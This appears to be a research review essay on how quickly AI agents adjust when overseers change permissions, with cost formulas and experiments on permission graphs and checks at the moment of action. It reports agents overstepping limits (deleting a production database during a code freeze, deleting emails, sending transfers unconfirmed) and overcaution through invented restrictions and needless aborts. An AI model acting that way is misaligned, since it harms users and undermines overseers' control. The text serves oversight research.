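*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats slow adjustment itself as the danger for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its method divides the forecast change by the largest change from which the agent has reliably recovered in time. If the ratio exceeds 1, the method restricts the agent to safer actions until the forecast improves. In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, the method reduced violations mainly just after traffic conditions changed. But those conditions had an even chance of switching at every step, which is more often than any overseer changes the rules.

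### The price of a delay

The harm from a lag depends on how often the agent does something irreversible:

*expected wrong actions = action lag × irreversible actions per step × share of them that the new rule forbids*

Suppose an agent takes an average of one irreversible action every ten steps, and its overseer has just forbidden all such actions. If the agent takes 5 steps to adjust to the change, it will take 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 forbidden actions on average. If it takes 50 steps to adjust, the average rises to 5.

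The average makes the shorter lag look safer than it is. If the actions come at random, with a one in ten chance at each step, the probability of at least one wrong action is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, for a lag of 5 steps and 99.5 per cent for a lag of 50. If a single wrong action would be a disaster, cutting the lag to 5 steps is not enough. An agent that instead checked its permission immediately before each irreversible action would make one check every ten steps on average, and would go wrong only if the permission disappeared between the check and the action.

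Agents have taken irreversible actions that they shouldn't have. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews nine reported incidents. In one, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. In another, the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She attributed this to the agent losing her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes three models that sent a bank transfer without asking for confirmation.

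These cases are weak evidence that slow revision causes harm. The models in *AgentAbstain* followed their instructions. The email agent had received the right rule and lost it, which is a failure of memory. The database case would support the claim if the agent was still following rules from before the freeze, but the brief account doesn't establish that.

A more basic objection is that a service can make the agent's lag harmless by checking permission itself at the moment of action. Santos-Grueiro built a check that requires one complete, current approval for the exact change and doesn't combine valid parts of different approvals. In the main experiment, it let no unauthorised change through and added an average delay of less than a millisecond. But it enforces only the conditions someone has written into the policy, so an agent can't learn from it that a reviewer has become stricter.

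### Cancelling only what a revision affects

A check at the moment of action can establish that an old approval no longer holds. It doesn't settle which other approvals the agent can keep when an instruction changes only in part. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, designed a record of permissions for this purpose. Each node in the graph is something the user has authorised, a fact from a trusted source, or a consequence worked out from the two. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. When the user revises an instruction, the program finds

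*affected nodes = nodes the revision changes + everything that depends on them*

It recalculates these and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose a user has authorised flights for two passengers, A and B, at no more than $100 each, and then moves B's trip to Saturday. B's old date, the flight chosen for it and the payment for that flight are no longer valid. Everything about A still is. The agent finds a Saturday flight for B and applies this rule:

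*payment authorised = price is current, and price ≤ limit, and the limit still stands*

If the flight costs $80, the agent can book it within the existing limit. If it costs $120, the agent asks the user only to raise B's limit. An agent that ignored the revision would book the wrong day, and one that cancelled every permission would have to ask about A again.

Wang and colleagues tested the graph with three models, each on 164 simulated airline and shop tasks. Without the graph, the agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of the 492 runs. That number fell to 8 with the graph and to 41 with the best of three other safeguards. The task completion rate rose or stayed level in five of the six combinations of model and domain, so the agents weren't safer merely because they did less.

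Another test changed permissions or facts just before an agent acted and let the agent ask the user up to four questions. A program that cancelled all permissions after each change safely completed only 37.5 per cent of the cases because it ran out of questions. The graph safely completed 91.7 per cent. The test used fixed rules and no language model, so it shows that the bookkeeping works but does not show how well agents revise their beliefs.

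Developers also have to specify the graph's dependencies correctly. If they forget that a payment depends on a date, the old payment stays authorised after the date changes. Only a recognised event can update the graph, so it doesn't adjust when an overseer's standards change without any announcement.

### Too loose and too strict

An agent can believe that oversight is looser or stricter than it is. The two errors have different consequences, and the agent discovers them in different ways.

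| The agent believes oversight is | Result | How it could discover the error |
|---|---|---|
| Looser than it is | It takes forbidden actions | Through a refusal if software enforces the rule, otherwise only when someone notices |
| Stricter than it is | It stops or asks unnecessarily | By trying or asking, which it may have given up |

An agent that wrongly thinks an action is forbidden collects no evidence about it, similar to how agents that trusted a partner stopped checking its work. So the error can last indefinitely, though it usually does less damage.

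Suppose a forbidden action costs *L* and needlessly holding back costs *S*. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability that the action is permitted exceeds

*L ÷ (L + S)*

If *L* is nine times *S*, the agent needs to be 90 per cent sure that it still has permission. If the overseer has a 2 per cent chance of withdrawing permission each round, the agent's confidence is 90.4 per cent five rounds after the last confirmation (0.98⁵) and 88.6 per cent after six. It can therefore act on old permission for five rounds and should then check. If *L* is 99 times *S*, the agent needs to be 99 per cent sure, but its confidence falls to 98 per cent after one round, so it should check every time.

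Santos-Grueiro measured both errors in another experiment by telling models whether the system had flagged an approval as invalid and then making them go ahead or abort. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 flagged cases. GPT went ahead in only 4, but it also aborted all 54 cases in which the approval was valid. It responded that it needed to check again, which the experiment didn't allow. In the main experiment, where it could check, GPT completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed. A model can therefore look too strict because it has no way to check again.

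Agents can also invent restrictions and permissions in their own notes. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when a conversation becomes too long to keep. Two small open models invented a restriction in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of summaries, and a permission in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Replacing the invented permissions with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but removing invented restrictions didn't reliably reduce unnecessary requests for confirmation.

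Rewording the instructions helped more with restrictions. The original prompt said vaguely that some actions needed approval. When Chu replaced this with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent in new tasks. When the agents did need approval, they asked for it about as often as before. The new sentence was accurate because the rules or the user's request stated every approval requirement, which is not always true in practice.

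### Notice, questions and caution

If overseers always announced when they changed permission or oversight, agents might not need to infer it. When notices were given, three of the five models almost never acted without permission after it was withdrawn, which is encouraging. But a notice has to arrive in time, and in 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions, the agent had sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

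The agent also has to remember the notice. Of the 42 invented permissions that Chu traced, 18 came from approvals that the overseer had withdrawn earlier in the same conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that summarising a conversation can erase the rules an agent should follow, and recommends storing those rules separately. Overseers also can't give notice of a change in their own behaviour that they haven't recognised. Reviewers who gradually write fewer comments, for example, may not know that they have become more lenient.

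An agent can avoid some of these problems by asking. GPT's results with the status tool are the best evidence for this, but the tool reported the actual state of the permission, and a person's answer can be less reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for an agent, most of which told it to ask before acting. The agent still took 148 actions beyond its task, 133 of which users had approved when asked. Asking before every small step could make such approvals more common by tiring people out. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a game in which the agent decides whether to act or ask while the human decides whether to trust or oversee. In its test with language-model agents, a second model played the human, so it doesn't show how tired or busy people would respond.

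The third reply is that slow revision is a safeguard, because some signals are mistaken or forged. An agent that believes every message will raise false alarms. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents damaged correct work when users falsely accused them of errors. When the researchers blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time, unnecessary corrections fell by about 72 per cent.

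That remedy slows down one kind of action without slowing the revision of beliefs. Rather than being slow in general, an agent should decide how quickly to act by considering what would happen if the signal were false. When a message says that permission has ended, the agent should normally pause at once, since a false message would then only cause a delay. When a message grants new permission for something irreversible, the agent should first confirm it through a channel it has reason to trust. Pausing does not mean undoing what has already been done, which is how the falsely accused agents caused damage. Pausing can also do harm, for example if an agent stops halfway through moving a company's records, so the overseer should specify a safe stopping point in advance.

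### The measurement nobody has made

No published study appears to measure how quickly a language model infers an unannounced change in an overseer's standards. *PolicyBank* (2026) comes close. Its agents use feedback to better understand what a written policy is meant to allow, but learning the intended rules is different from noticing that they have changed. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) follows agents through a series of rule changes and finds that their performance often improves and then slips back, but the rules are part of the tasks rather than set by an overseer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their permissions, but its runs last at most five minutes and 35 turns, which is too short to show failures that develop over days.

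To test this directly, an experimenter could replace the partner in the earlier examples with an overseer who approves nine in ten requests of a certain kind for 50 rounds, then only two in ten, without explanation. The experimenter would ask the model to forecast each decision and count how many refusals in a row it takes for the model to revise its forecast. In the earlier examples, the count was two or 28, depending on whether the agent allowed for changes. The experimenter should also test an overseer who becomes more lenient, and would then also have to record whether the model keeps making requests at all.
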